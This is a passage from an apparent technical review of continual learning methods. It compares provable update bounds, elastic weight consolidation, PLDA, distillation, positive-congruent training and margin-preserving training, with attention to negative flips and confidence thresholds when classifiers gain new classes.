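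Krukowski, Helm and colleagues (2025), in *InTAct*, prove a limit on change only for the final classifier layers, not the whole network. They record the range of values that old data produced inside the classifier and penalise any update that changes a layer's output within those ranges. If the penalty ends up small, their theorem limits how much each protected layer has changed. Earlier parts of the model can still shift an old image's features out of the protected ranges. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions of objects, between 96.1% and 97.0% of the old feature values were still within those ranges after the last stage.

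### How many examples a proof needs

With the single input (2, 1), raising either weight only increases the confidence, so a region that has to satisfy only that example has no upper limit. Such a region would guarantee almost nothing about other inputs, so the proof has to account for the size of the sample.

If $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. To establish the requirement with probability $1-\beta$ from $N$ examples, the worst-case average on those examples must be at most

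$$\delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

At 95% certainty, the allowance for chance is 8.7 percentage points with 200 examples, 3.9 with 1,000 and 1.2 with 10,000. Proving an error rate of at most 10% from 1,000 examples therefore requires a worst-case error of 6.1% or less on the sample. With fewer than 150 examples, even a sample with no errors cannot prove that limit. The replay version of their algorithm draws 200 examples per task. They also give a bound from Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only a finite variance but can be much weaker. For a pass-or-fail requirement and 1,000 examples, its allowance can reach 7.1 points, compared with 3.9 above.

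For a pass-or-fail requirement, 29 passes in a row are enough to establish a pass rate of at least 90%, as with the test lesions earlier. Hoeffding's inequality requires about five times as many because it also covers measures that can take any value between 0 and 1.

The examples must not have been used to choose the box, since a search can fit the box to the peculiarities of a sample. The paper calls for held-out data, but its algorithm listing uses one dataset both to train the model and to search for the box. An updater should keep a fresh random sample for the final check. If several saved boxes remain available, $\beta$ must be divided among them, because each box is another chance for the proof to be wrong. The result also applies only to the population that the sample came from, so it would no longer apply if the camera changed.

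### How much the models learned

For the MNIST experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues split the ten digits into five pairs and used a small network with two convolutional layers. In the class-incremental setting, they report average accuracy competitive with other methods that store no old data, together with a proven floor. The paper shows those averages only in plots, but it tabulates how well the network learned the second pair of digits:

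| How the algorithm chose the region | Accuracy on the second pair |
|---|---|
| no guidance | 20% |
| 5% of weights frozen, chosen from old data | 39% |
| 82.5% of weights frozen, chosen from look-ahead data | 73% |

Without guidance, the updated network misclassified four out of five new digits, so an update can be provably safe on the old task and still fail to learn the new one. Look-ahead data helped a great deal, but results varied widely over the 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points for the 73% result and about 25 points for the 39% result. When the look-ahead version froze 95% of the weights, accuracy on the new digits fell to between 5% and 7%.

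Stored data also helped. The replay experiments used buffers of 1,000, 5,000 and 15,000 examples, and with the largest, the method outperformed A-GEM, an established replay method, in the class-incremental setting. But 15,000 images are a quarter of MNIST's training set, much larger than the exemplar memories most updaters have. The accuracy targets were also modest, since the algorithm moved on to the next pair once it reached 65% on the current one for MNIST or 55% for CIFAR-10.

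For CIFAR-10, according to the paper's appendix, the region covered only a small classifier that received image features from a larger network. The updates did not change the larger network, which avoids most of the trouble with depth. The experiment used eight of the ten classes, in pairs such as cat and truck. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call class-incremental learning on this dataset extremely challenging for every method they tried, although their own method preserved accuracy on the first pair much better than the other methods did.

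The hate-speech experiments kept even less of the model trainable. Five language models turned comments into lists of numbers, and a single linear layer learned to label each comment as hateful or not. The layer learned first from the Jigsaw dataset, and each update then trained it on one of five other datasets. Each update had to keep Jigsaw accuracy, averaged over the two labels, from falling below a floor. The proven floors were high enough to be useful. Accuracy on the new dataset was sometimes slightly lower than without the constraint, and sometimes equal to or higher than with a soft weight penalty instead. The paper again plots these results without listing the values. A single linear layer is the easiest case for interval arithmetic, and the two labels stayed the same, so the experiments test a change of data, not the addition of a class.

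Computing time is not the main obstacle at this scale. Training on two pairs of MNIST digits took 43 seconds with the safe region, 70 seconds with InterContiNet and 16 seconds with ordinary training.

### From accuracy to confidence

A proof about accuracy guarantees the predicted labels but not the confidence scores. In the two-weight example, the label stays correct until each weight has moved by 1.17, but by then the confidence has fallen to 0.5. With ten classes, a classifier can predict the correct label while giving it a probability barely above 10%.

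A confidence floor could replace the accuracy requirement. Let $p_y$ be the probability that the model gives to the true class, and set

$$\phi_{\text{floor}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_y < t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The average of $\phi_{\text{floor}}$ over the protected set is the share of its members that fall below the threshold. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not run this version, but their method already includes everything it needs. Interval arithmetic gives a certified lower limit on $p_y$, because the logits that make an error most likely also make $p_y$ as low as possible. Their search uses the average of $p_y$, which they call soft accuracy, because accuracy changes in jumps and so can't guide the search. The final check would have to examine each example separately, since an average of 0.95 could come from 90 predictions at 1.0 and ten at 0.5.

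The floor leaves less room for learning. In the two-weight example, it reduces the permitted movement of each weight from 1.17 to 0.43, which shrinks the area of the square to 14% of its former size. With more weights, the same reduction along every side would shrink the volume much further. The floor should apply only to old examples on which the classifier ought to stay highly confident.

Existing bounds on the margin can serve the same purpose. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives limits on the gap between the top two classes when weights move, and the limit is simplest when only the final layer changes. If the true class leads every other class by at least $m$, then with $K$ classes

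$$p_y \ge \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-m}}.$$

To guarantee a confidence of 0.9 from the margin alone, a proof must establish that the top logit leads every other logit by at least 2.20 with two classes and 4.39 with ten. The required lead increases with each added class.

Calibration is harder to certify because the definition of a safe update requires an average of separate terms for each example. ECE is not such an average, since an update can move examples between the confidence groups it compares. The operator could instead limit confident mistakes by setting $\phi$ to 1 whenever any wrong class can reach the threshold. Each wrong class can be checked with interval arithmetic, using its highest possible logit and the lowest possible logits of all the others. On a random sample that includes the deployed model's errors, this would give an upper limit on how often the system acts wrongly on old-class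 cases. It would also prevent an update from raising every score to 0.999, which a floor alone permits.

Two other measures, log loss and the Brier score, are averages over examples and generally get worse when confidence is misplaced. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) certifies limits on both when someone alters the input image. With pixel changes of up to 4/256 of the brightness range, an attack raised the Brier score from 0.048 to 0.104, and the best certified limit was 0.403, so the true worst case could be anywhere between 0.104 and 0.403. For log loss, the attack reached 0.407 and the limit was 0.690. If the weights of several layers could vary within set ranges instead of the image, the gap would probably be at least as wide.

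### The new class's own weights

A deployed system may have to add outputs for new classes, but neither set of class-incremental experiments appears to test this. InterContiNet's network has all ten outputs from the start, including those for digits it has not yet seen, and the network in *Provably Safe Model Updates* appears to have the same design. After training on one pair of digits, this second network was very confident in those classes even when it received images of the next pair. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore fed it random noise during training and applied a penalty, computed over all the classes, for favouring any output.

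With a fixed output layer, the box already includes the weights of future classes, and every worst-case calculation includes their highest possible logits, so the limits restrain a new class's logit. But if a hospital certifies a three-class model and later attaches a fourth output, the proof doesn't cover the new output's weights. Even if every old weight is frozen, the new logit can still lower the confidence in an old label or overturn it, as in the mole example.

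The updater can close this gap by giving the new output its own box and repeating the proof with the limit on new logits. Suppose the two-weight model gains a third class whose two weights start at zero. The old and new weights then share one allowance. The table shows how much of it remains for the new class if the confidence on the input (2, 1) must stay at or above 0.9.

| Permitted movement of each old weight | Highest safe logit for the new class | Permitted movement of each new weight |
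|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | −0.70 | none |

In the last row, the starting logit of 0 is already too high, so no box around the starting weights is safe, even though a movement of 0.43 was safe with two classes.

Even the row with the loosest limits can prevent the new class from reaching the threshold. Suppose a typical new-class example is the input (−1, 2), and the old weights stay frozen. Inside the box, the new class's logit on that example can reach at most 0.99, for a confidence of 0.625. The classifier picks the right label, but its confidence is below the threshold, so a doctor has to decide. New weights of (−1, 2) would raise that confidence to 0.989 and leave the old example at 0.943, so high confidence is possible on both examples. The box excludes those weights because of its shape, and a region slanted in their direction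 could include them.

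## Experiments that hold weights, features or outputs still

An updater can also use methods that come without a proof, but then it has to test the result. Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. The updater can add a term to the loss that grows as the model's weights or outputs move away from their old values. It can also freeze the part of the network that turns an image into features and train only what comes after it. Each method leaves a different way for a new class to change an old confidence score.

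### Weights: a spring on each one

The best-known weight penalty is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It adds a cost to the loss on the new data:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

The cost acts like a spring that pulls each weight $\theta_i$ back towards its old value. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of all the springs together, and $F_i$, the Fisher information, sets the stiffness of each one. As van de Ven (2025) explains in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, $F_i$ measures how much the network's output would change after a small change in that weight. The definition takes old inputs $x$, draws labels $y$ from the model's own probabilities, and averages a squared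 slope:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

In the two-weight example from the previous section, the input (2, 1) gives $F_1 = 0.114$ and $F_2 = 0.028$. The first weight has twice the effect on the score, so the penalty for moving it is four times as large. Suppose again that the new data alone would move the weights from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.3), and that the new loss grows as half the squared distance from that point. With $\lambda = 10$, the weights settle at (1.17, 0.34) and the old example keeps a confidence of 0.936. With $\lambda = 1$, they settle at (0.87, 0.31) and the confidence drops to 0.886, below a 90% threshold. The right $\lambda$ depends on how strongly the new data pull the weights away from their old values, which the updater can't know in advance.

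Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. When the penalty was equally strong for every weight, the network still performed fairly well on the first task but could not learn the second properly. When the Fisher information set the strength for each weight, the network did both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and confirmed that the penalty greatly reduces forgetting, though it slightly impairs learning of the new task.

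In those tests the classes were always the same ten digits. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias point out in *Three types of incremental learning* (2022) that adding classes is harder because the network has to tell apart classes it never sees together. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) leaves class-incremental learning out of its experiments because earlier work had found that elastic weight consolidation does poorly there. One possible cause, judging from the formula, is that the updater calculates $F_i$ before the new class exists. The penalty therefore doesn't cover the new output's weights, and nothing in it stops the new logit from rising on a picture of a mole.

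The penalty also has a weakness at high confidence. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, work out the Fisher information for the final-layer weights $w_k$ behind class $k$, using the true label in place of a drawn one:

$$F_{w_k} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p_k - y_k)^2\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.971, the first factor is 0.0009. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.25, nearly 300 times as large. The most confident right answers therefore contribute least to the stiffness of the springs, even though the system acts alone on them. The low value is accurate as a local measurement, because a small change in the weights barely affects a confidence near 1, but it is a poor guide to the effect of the larger changes that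 training can make.

Drawing the label from the model's probabilities, as the original definition requires, reduces the problem. With two classes the factor becomes $p(1-p)$, and the ratio falls from nearly 300 to about nine. Van de Ven compared five ways of calculating the Fisher information on CIFAR-10, telling the network at test time which pair of classes to choose from. Accuracy was 84.91% with the exact calculation, 83.28% with the true-label version, and 69.53% without a penalty. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of every logit while calculating $F_i$, which makes $F_i$ large when the model is confident and right. They report that this clearly outperformed the ordinary penalty when classes arrived in stages and the updater stored no old examples.

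### Features: freezing everything before the classifier

If the features of an old image can't change, a new class can affect its score only through the classifier on top. Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, build such a system, called PLDA. A large pretrained network, which they never update, turns each image into a list of numbers $z$. The classifier stores the average $\mu_i$ of these lists for each class, along with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how images typically spread around their class average. It then measures how far an image lies from each class:

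$$d_i(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_i)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_i)}, \qquad \text{score}(z) = \max_i \frac{1}{d_i(z)}$$

All classes share a covariance $\Sigma$, which PLDA calculates once from the classes known at deployment and then fixes. It also keeps those classes' averages fixed. To learn a new class, it updates only that class's average as labelled examples come in, so an image's distance from each original class stays exactly the same. One sentence about efficiency in the paper mentions updating the shared covariance, but doing so would contradict the method's definition and change the distances from all the original classes.

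The score can still change, because it is a maximum over all the learned classes. Suppose a mole lies at a distance of 2 from the average mole, for a score of 0.5. If the system learns dermatofibroma and the average dermatofibroma lies at a distance of 1.6 from this mole, the nearest class changes and the score rises to 0.625. The score rises whenever a new class becomes the nearest. A mole that passed the threshold before will therefore still pass it after its label becomes wrong, and no doctor will see it.

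If the new class lies slightly farther away than the old one, at 2.1 for example, neither the label nor the score changes. But the image is almost equally close to two classes, so the probability that "mole" is right may have fallen a lot. A softmax would reflect this, as in the earlier mole example, but PLDA's score can't. An updater could add a check on the difference between the two smallest distances. The score is also an inverse distance, not a probability, so someone would have to measure how often predictions at each score are right before using it as a confidence.

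PLDA does have one useful safeguard. Until a new class has 30 labelled examples, the system treats any image closest to that class as unfamiliar and sends the image to a person. Flips to the new class therefore go to a person at first and become automatic only later.

Kaymak and colleagues deployed the system with half the classes of each dataset and later supplied 50 images of each remaining class. On CIFAR-100 it reached an accuracy of 85.28%, compared with 85.73% for the same kind of classifier built from all the data at once. When they gave each new class its own covariance matrix, accuracy fell to 82.90%, probably because 50 images are too few to estimate one. Accuracy on the original classes declined slightly as the system learned new ones. The system was weaker at detecting unfamiliar images, with an F-score between 76% and 81%. This score combines the share of new-class images found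 with the share of alarms that were right. The thresholds made those two shares roughly equal, so the system missed about a fifth to a quarter of the images it should have referred.

These results depend heavily on the frozen network. Average accuracy over three datasets was 87.91% with DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, and 66.71% with a smaller network whose training excluded classes resembling the test classes. Some of that difference comes from network size, but a hospital would still need to check that the frozen features can separate a dermatofibroma from a mole.

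### Outputs: copying the old model's answers

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, put the constraint on what the model outputs. Their method needs no old images. Before training, it records the old model's probabilities for every new-class image. During training, the updated model has to learn the new labels and also reproduce those recorded probabilities:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{old}}, \qquad L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{old}} q_k^{\text{old}}\log q_k^{\text{new}}, \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{old}} p_j^{1/T}}$$

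With $T = 2$, the value they chose, the small probabilities count for more. The mole's probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 become 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100, so the updated model also has to copy which wrong class the old model gave the higher probability.

Li and Hoiem designed this for separate tasks, each with its own outputs. When old and new classes share a softmax, the distillation loss doesn't constrain the new logit or the overall level of the old ones. If the old logits stay at 4, 1 and 0, $L_{\text{old}}$ is the same whether dermatofibroma gets a logit of −5 or 7, because the loss doesn't include the new logit. The loss also depends only on the differences between the old logits, so it stays the same if training lowers all three by 3, to 1, −2 and −3. But with a new logit of 2, that shift changes the prediction from "mole" at 0.831 to "dermatofibroma" at 0.718.

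Another problem is that photographs from a new task may represent the old one poorly, as Li and Hoiem acknowledge, although preserving the outputs on them worked well in their experiments. Later tests with added classes were less favourable. Kaymak and colleagues ran the method on the same DINOv2 network, and its average accuracy was 59.29% when images of the new classes arrived in random order and 25.00% when the classes arrived in successive groups. PLDA averaged 87.43% with successive groups.

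Distillation works better when the old data is still available. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) compared several constraints on text classifiers trained on old and new examples together. A classifier for virtual assistant requests grew from 47 classes to 60, and one for news articles grew from three topics to four.

| Update method | Assistant: accuracy | Assistant: negative flips | News: accuracy | News: negative flips |
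|---|---|---|---|---|
| start again from the pretrained model | 83.9% | 3.2% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| continue from the deployed model | 83.8% | 2.4% | 87.9% | 4.2% |
| elastic weight consolidation | 83.6% | 2.0% | 87.9% | 4.3% |
| distillation | 83.8% | 2.0% | 87.6% | 3.6% |
| train only the bias terms | 81.6% | 3.3% | 86.8% | 4.9% |
| average the old and new weights | 83.2% | 1.4% | 87.6% | 3.6% |

Training only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, leaves nearly all the weights unchanged, but it produced more flips and lower accuracy than training everything. A small change in the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in the predictions. The last method computes $\alpha\theta^{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\theta^{\text{new}}$ after training, so the updater can try different values of $\alpha$ without retraining. It produced the fewest flips on the assistant data but lost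 some accuracy. On the news data, no method produced fewer flips than starting again. Schumann and colleagues measured accuracy and flips but not confidence, so the table doesn't show how many correct answers would have dropped below a threshold.

### Positive-congruent training

The positive-congruent training of Yan and colleagues changes distillation to favour the old model's right answers over its mistakes. Its focal distillation loss adds the following term to the usual training loss:

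$$L_{\text{focal}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\alpha + \beta\cdot\mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i)\bigr]\,D_i, \qquad D_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z_i^{\text{new}} - z_i^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

Every training example gets the weight $\alpha$, and those that the old model classified correctly get an extra $\beta$. The distance $D_i$ compares the logits directly, so unlike the loss of Li and Hoiem, it increases when all the old logits shift by the same amount. Yan and colleagues also tried comparing softened probabilities, which reduced flips effectively only at a very high temperature, around $T = 100$, where the comparison behaves almost like one of logits. Li and Hoiem had found that the choice of distance made little difference to accuracy, the measure they used.

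The main experiment trained the same kind of network twice on ImageNet, with no new classes. The old model's error rate was 30.24%.

| Weight where the old model was wrong | Weight where it was right | New error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| 1 | 1 | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.59% | 2.75% |
| 1 | 6 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 11 | 30.44% | 2.39% |
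| 1 | 21 | 33.55% | 6.94% |

Copying the old model's outputs only on examples it got right worked worse than copying them on all examples. Yan and colleagues' explanation is that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples before it can avoid flips. The best setting still pulls the new model towards the old model's mistakes, at one-sixth of the strength used for its correct answers. Giving more weight to the true labels of examples the old model got right, without copying its outputs, left the flip rate at 5.72%.

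The error rates also show that focal distillation removed about two-thirds of the new model's corrections of the old model's mistakes, as well as nearly two-thirds of the flips. The new model corrected 6.39% of the images without the constraint and 2.12% with the best setting. Losing those corrections is tolerable when the second model has nothing new to learn, but updates are normally meant to improve the model.

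Adding classes sharply reduced the benefit. In another experiment, the old model was trained on 500 ImageNet classes and the new one on all 1,000. On images of the original 500, the flip rate was 8.05% without the constraint, 7.37% when the loss compared logits, and 7.07% when it compared softened probabilities. Even the better version raised the error rate on those classes from 23.65% to 24.14%, because it prevented about 1.0 point of flips but lost about 1.5 points of corrections. The benefit may have shrunk partly because the old model has no logits for the new classes, so matching its outputs doesn't directly limit the new model's logits for those classes. New-class images also get the base weight, since the old model is never right on them, and on those images the loss rewards high scores for old classes.

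Yan and colleagues did not measure calibration, but they estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among several networks. Images that flipped tended to be more uncertain than the rest, though the two groups overlapped. Focal distillation removed flips at nearly the same rate at every level of uncertainty. If that also holds for the deployed model's own confidence, the number of confident flips would fall roughly in proportion to the total. The loss ignores confidence, so an answer that was right at 0.51 gets the same weight as one that was right at 0.99.

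### Which examples to protect most

*NeuroGuard* (Sakai and Hotta, 2026) instead gives the most weight to the old examples on which the deployed model was least certain. Its experiments use unbalanced data, in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest, and five stored images per class. For each stored image in a training batch, the method computes the gap between the old model's two largest probabilities. It ranks these images from the widest gap to the narrowest and sets each image's distillation weight to its rank divided by the average rank. With 99 stored images in a batch, the image with the widest gap gets a weight of 0.02 and the one with the narrowest gets 1.98.

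NeuroGuard also changes how fast the features learn. It multiplies the training steps of the last convolutional stage by

$$g = 0.75 + 0.35\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{s-0.5}{0.15}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The signal $s$ averages two measurements taken before training on the new classes. One is the old model's uncertainty about the incoming images. The other, which Sakai and Hotta call leakage, is the probability that stored old images already give to the new outputs. More leakage leads to larger steps, so the features change faster just when the old images look most exposed.

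The full method raised accuracy in all five test settings, by 0.99 to 3.60 points over the replay method it builds on. On CIFAR-100 in ten stages, accuracy rose from 21.62% to 24.15%, with gains on both old and new classes. The variable step size produced much of the improvement in some settings, and the other two parts did in others. Sakai and Hotta tested the example weighting by itself in only one run, where it raised accuracy from 24.72% to 25.14%. The same configuration without the weighting averaged 18.73% over three runs elsewhere in the paper, so a difference of 0.42 points in one run is weak evidence. They report accuracy but not flips or calibration. Measuring leakage again after training would show how much confidence the old images had lost to the new classes, but they use leakage only to set the step size.

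The table shows each rule applied to four old examples from a two-class problem. For elastic weight consolidation, it gives the factor that each example contributes to the Fisher information of the final layer. The numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Deployed model's answer | Fisher information, true labels | Fisher information, reversed logits | Positive-congruent training | NeuroGuard |
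|---|---|---|---|---|
| right at 0.97 | 0.0009 | 0.94 | 6 | 0.6 |
| right at 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 6 | 1.4 |
| wrong at 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.0009 | 1 | 0.6 |
| wrong at 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.4 |

An operator who relies on a threshold wants confident right answers (the first row) held firmly and confident mistakes (the third row) left free to change. Positive-congruent training and the reversed logits both tend to do this. The true-label Fisher information does the opposite, but a model makes few confident mistakes on its own training images, so how it treats them will seldom matter much. NeuroGuard doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it holds confident answers least.

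NeuroGuard's choice makes sense if the aim is accuracy, because uncertain predictions are the first to change label and confident ones can shift further before they do. But a threshold of 0.9 adds a second boundary, far from the one where labels change. A prediction at 0.91 falls below the threshold, and the case goes to a doctor, once the new class receives more than 1.1% of the probability. For a prediction at 0.99, the limit is 9.1%. To keep the protected set above the threshold, an updater could put the extra weight on correct predictions just over 0.9, and less on those at 0.99 or 0.55. None of these studies tried that. Ricci and colleagues leave the choice of examples much as it was and change the logits instead, adding a bias during training to preserve the old classes' margins.

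## Experiments on margins and the cost to new classes

An image's margin is the logit of its true class minus the highest logit among the other classes. If the old logits stay fixed, adding a class cannot increase any image's margin and will reduce some. Retraining can spread the classes out again, but only if the feature space has room. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, calculate how much room there is in an idealised network. In this network, each class has a direction in feature space, and an image's logit for that class is the cosine of the angle between the image's features and that direction, times a fixed scale. Training moves the directions as far apart as possible.

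With only two features, the directions spread evenly around a circle, and the largest margin that all $K$ classes can have at once is $1-\cos(2\pi/K)$ before scaling. It falls from 0.69 with five classes to 0.19 with ten. With at least $K-1$ features, the largest margin is $K/(K-1)$, which falls only from 1.020 with 50 classes to 1.010 with 100. A standard ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 features, so crowding alone should shrink its margins on CIFAR-100 by about 1%.

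Margins in real networks also shrink because images scatter around their class's direction and because a new class often resembles an old one. Jiang and colleagues trained a two-feature network on cars, trucks, cats and dogs, and in all five runs the cat and dog directions ended up next to each other. Forcing them apart lowered accuracy to 89.95%, compared with about 92% for the other arrangements. A new class is therefore likely to end up beside the old class it resembles and to take most of its room from that class. Ricci and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10, where adding dogs interfered with learning cats.

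High confidence in an old label does not protect an image from being misclassified after an update, because that confidence only compares the old classes with one another. Suppose four old classes lie at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the scale is 30, a value that Jiang and colleagues cite from practice. An image of the first class at 30° has a margin of 11 and a confidence above 0.9999. If an update adds a class at 45°, the image is closer to the new class's direction than to its own, and the model assigns it to the new class with a confidence of 0.95. The system therefore acts on its prediction both before and after the update, but the prediction after the update is wrong.

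### Margin Preserving Training

Ricci and colleagues try to keep the old margins wide by making the old classes harder to get right during training. Their method, Margin Preserving Training, adds a fixed bias $k$ to every new class's logit inside the loss:

$$L_\Delta = -\log\frac{e^{z_y+\Delta_y}}{\sum_i e^{z_i+\Delta_i}}, \qquad \Delta_i = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i \text{ is an old class},\\ k & \text{if } i \text{ is a new class}.\end{cases}$$

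The mole has old logits of 4, 1 and 0 and a dermatofibroma logit of 2. With $k=4$, the loss adds 4 to the new logit, making it 6, so the mole counts as misclassified. Training has to change the logits until the correct class has the largest one even with this bias. The deployed model doesn't add the bias, so the correct class then leads dermatofibroma by 4 more than it did in the loss.

The same bias weakens the new classes. It gives a picture of a dermatofibroma a head start of 4, so training has less reason to find features that set dermatofibromas apart. To offset this, Ricci and colleagues add focal distillation (copying a model's outputs, with extra weight on its right answers) from two models. One is the deployed model, and the other is a reference model trained separately on all the classes without a bias:

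$$L = L_\Delta + \lambda L_{\text{FD}}(\text{old model}) + \lambda L_{\text{FD}}(\text{reference model}).$$

Ricci and colleagues trained every model from scratch, and the updated models learned from the full dataset, including all the old training data. Anyone using the method this way would need every old image and two complete training runs. The results therefore don't show how well the method works with a small exemplar memory.

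In each experiment, the old model knew half the classes and the updated model learned all of them. Ricci and colleagues report the error on the old classes and on all classes. The two halves have the same number of test images, so the error on the new classes is twice the overall error, minus the old-class error, and the tables add this figure. ELODI, an earlier method, distils from eight new models and one old one. The "probabilities" and "logits" versions differ in which outputs the distillation compares.

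When the old and new models were both ResNet-18 networks, the results were:

| Dataset | Training method | Old-class error | New-class error | Overall error | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 40.40% | 37.84% | 39.12% | 14.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | focal distillation, probabilities | 39.44% | 38.14% | 38.79% | 11.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | ELODI | 37.98% | 38.92% | 38.45% | 10.56% |
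| CIFAR-100 | Margin Preserving, probabilities | 34.32% | 42.78% | 38.55% | 9.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Margin Preserving, logits | 35.28% | 41.94% | 38.61% | 9.26% |
| ImageNet-1k | ordinary | 28.40% | 37.36% | 32.88% | 9.15% |
| ImageNet-1k | focal distillation, probabilities | 27.73% | 37.65% | 32.69% | 8.09% |
| ImageNet-1k | ELODI | 27.28% | 36.98% | 32.13% | 7.61% |
| ImageNet-1k | Margin Preserving, probabilities | 24.68% | 40.84% | 32.76% | 6.09% |
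| ImageNet-1k | Margin Preserving, logits | 25.46% | 42.78% | 34.12% | 6.02% |

The version that compares probabilities cut negative flips by about a third on both datasets. Overall error hardly changed, but errors shifted from old classes to new ones. On CIFAR-100, old-class error fell by 6.1 points and new-class error rose by 4.9. On ImageNet-1k, old-class error fell by 3.7 points and new-class error rose by 3.5. Ricci and colleagues conclude that the method does not simply sacrifice accuracy on new classes, but the loss of new-class accuracy in this table is large.

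Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, call this loss of ability to learn intransigence. They measure it at stage $k$ (here a count of stages, not the bias) as

$$I_k = a_k^{*} - a_{k,k},$$

where $a_{k,k}$ is the updated model's accuracy on the classes it has just learned and $a_k^{*}$ is the accuracy on them of a reference model trained on all the data at once. The ordinary retrained network is such a reference, so intransigence was 4.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 on ImageNet-1k.

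On CIFAR-100, Margin Preserving Training reduced flips and also corrected more of the old model's mistakes than ordinary training did (8.2% of old-class images, compared with 6.9%). In experiments by Yan and colleagues, focal distillation used alone reduced corrections as well as flips. By contrast, the bias in Margin Preserving Training makes it harder for a new class to displace any old class, whether or not the old model classified the image correctly.

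In the second set of experiments, the updated model was a ResNet-50, a deeper network than the old ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Training method | Old-class error | New-class error | Overall error | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 37.26% | 35.40% | 36.33% | 12.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | focal distillation, probabilities | 36.54% | 37.42% | 36.98% | 10.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | ELODI | 35.24% | 38.00% | 36.62% | 9.10% |
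| CIFAR-100 | Margin Preserving, probabilities | 33.02% | 39.12% | 36.07% | 8.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | Margin Preserving, logits | 35.10% | 39.46% | 37.28% | 9.42% |
| ImageNet-1k | ordinary | 22.32% | 30.44% | 26.38% | 6.14% |
| ImageNet-1k | focal distillation, probabilities | 21.78% | 30.28% | 26.03% | 5.21% |
| ImageNet-1k | ELODI | 20.42% | 28.30% | 24.36% | 4.27% |
| ImageNet-1k | Margin Preserving, probabilities | 19.23% | 30.67% | 24.95% | 3.79% |
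| ImageNet-1k | Margin Preserving, logits | 19.84% | 31.16% | 25.50% | 3.49% |

On ImageNet-1k, the version that compares probabilities nearly eliminated intransigence, lowering old-class error by 3.1 points and raising new-class error by only 0.2. On CIFAR-100, new-class error still rose by 3.7 points. ImageNet-1k has about 25 times as many training images, but Ricci and colleagues also used a smaller bias there, so the difference has at least two possible causes. ELODI had more flips than Margin Preserving Training on ImageNet-1k but the lowest error on new classes. Someone with enough compute for its eight extra models might reasonably prefer it.

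Another experiment used a larger network, a pretrained ViT-B/32, and retrained only its final classifier layer on CIFAR-100. Flips fell from 7.08% to 3.26%, but new-class error rose from 19.76% to 23.86%. Good fixed features therefore did not remove the conflict between reducing flips and learning new classes.

### The bias and the second model

Ricci and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. On ImageNet-1k with ResNet-18, the bias alone cut flips to 7.71% but raised new-class error by 4.7 points. Adding distillation recovered 1.2 of those points and cut flips further, to 6.09%. The results for distillation without a bias are identical to the earlier ones for focal distillation, so those runs appear to have used only the old model. If so, the experiment doesn't show how much the reference model helps.

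On CIFAR-100, raising $k$ generally reduced flips and kept overall error competitive. Ricci and colleagues chose $k=4$ there and $k=1.5$ for ImageNet-1k, where repeating the search would have taken too much compute. They acknowledge that the best value has to be found by experiment for each dataset.

### What removing the bias does to confidence

During training, the odds of an old class $i$ against a new class $j$ are $e^{z_i-z_j-k}$. If the logits stay fixed and the updater removes the bias, the odds become

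$$e^{z_i-z_j} = e^{k}\cdot e^{z_i-z_j-k},$$

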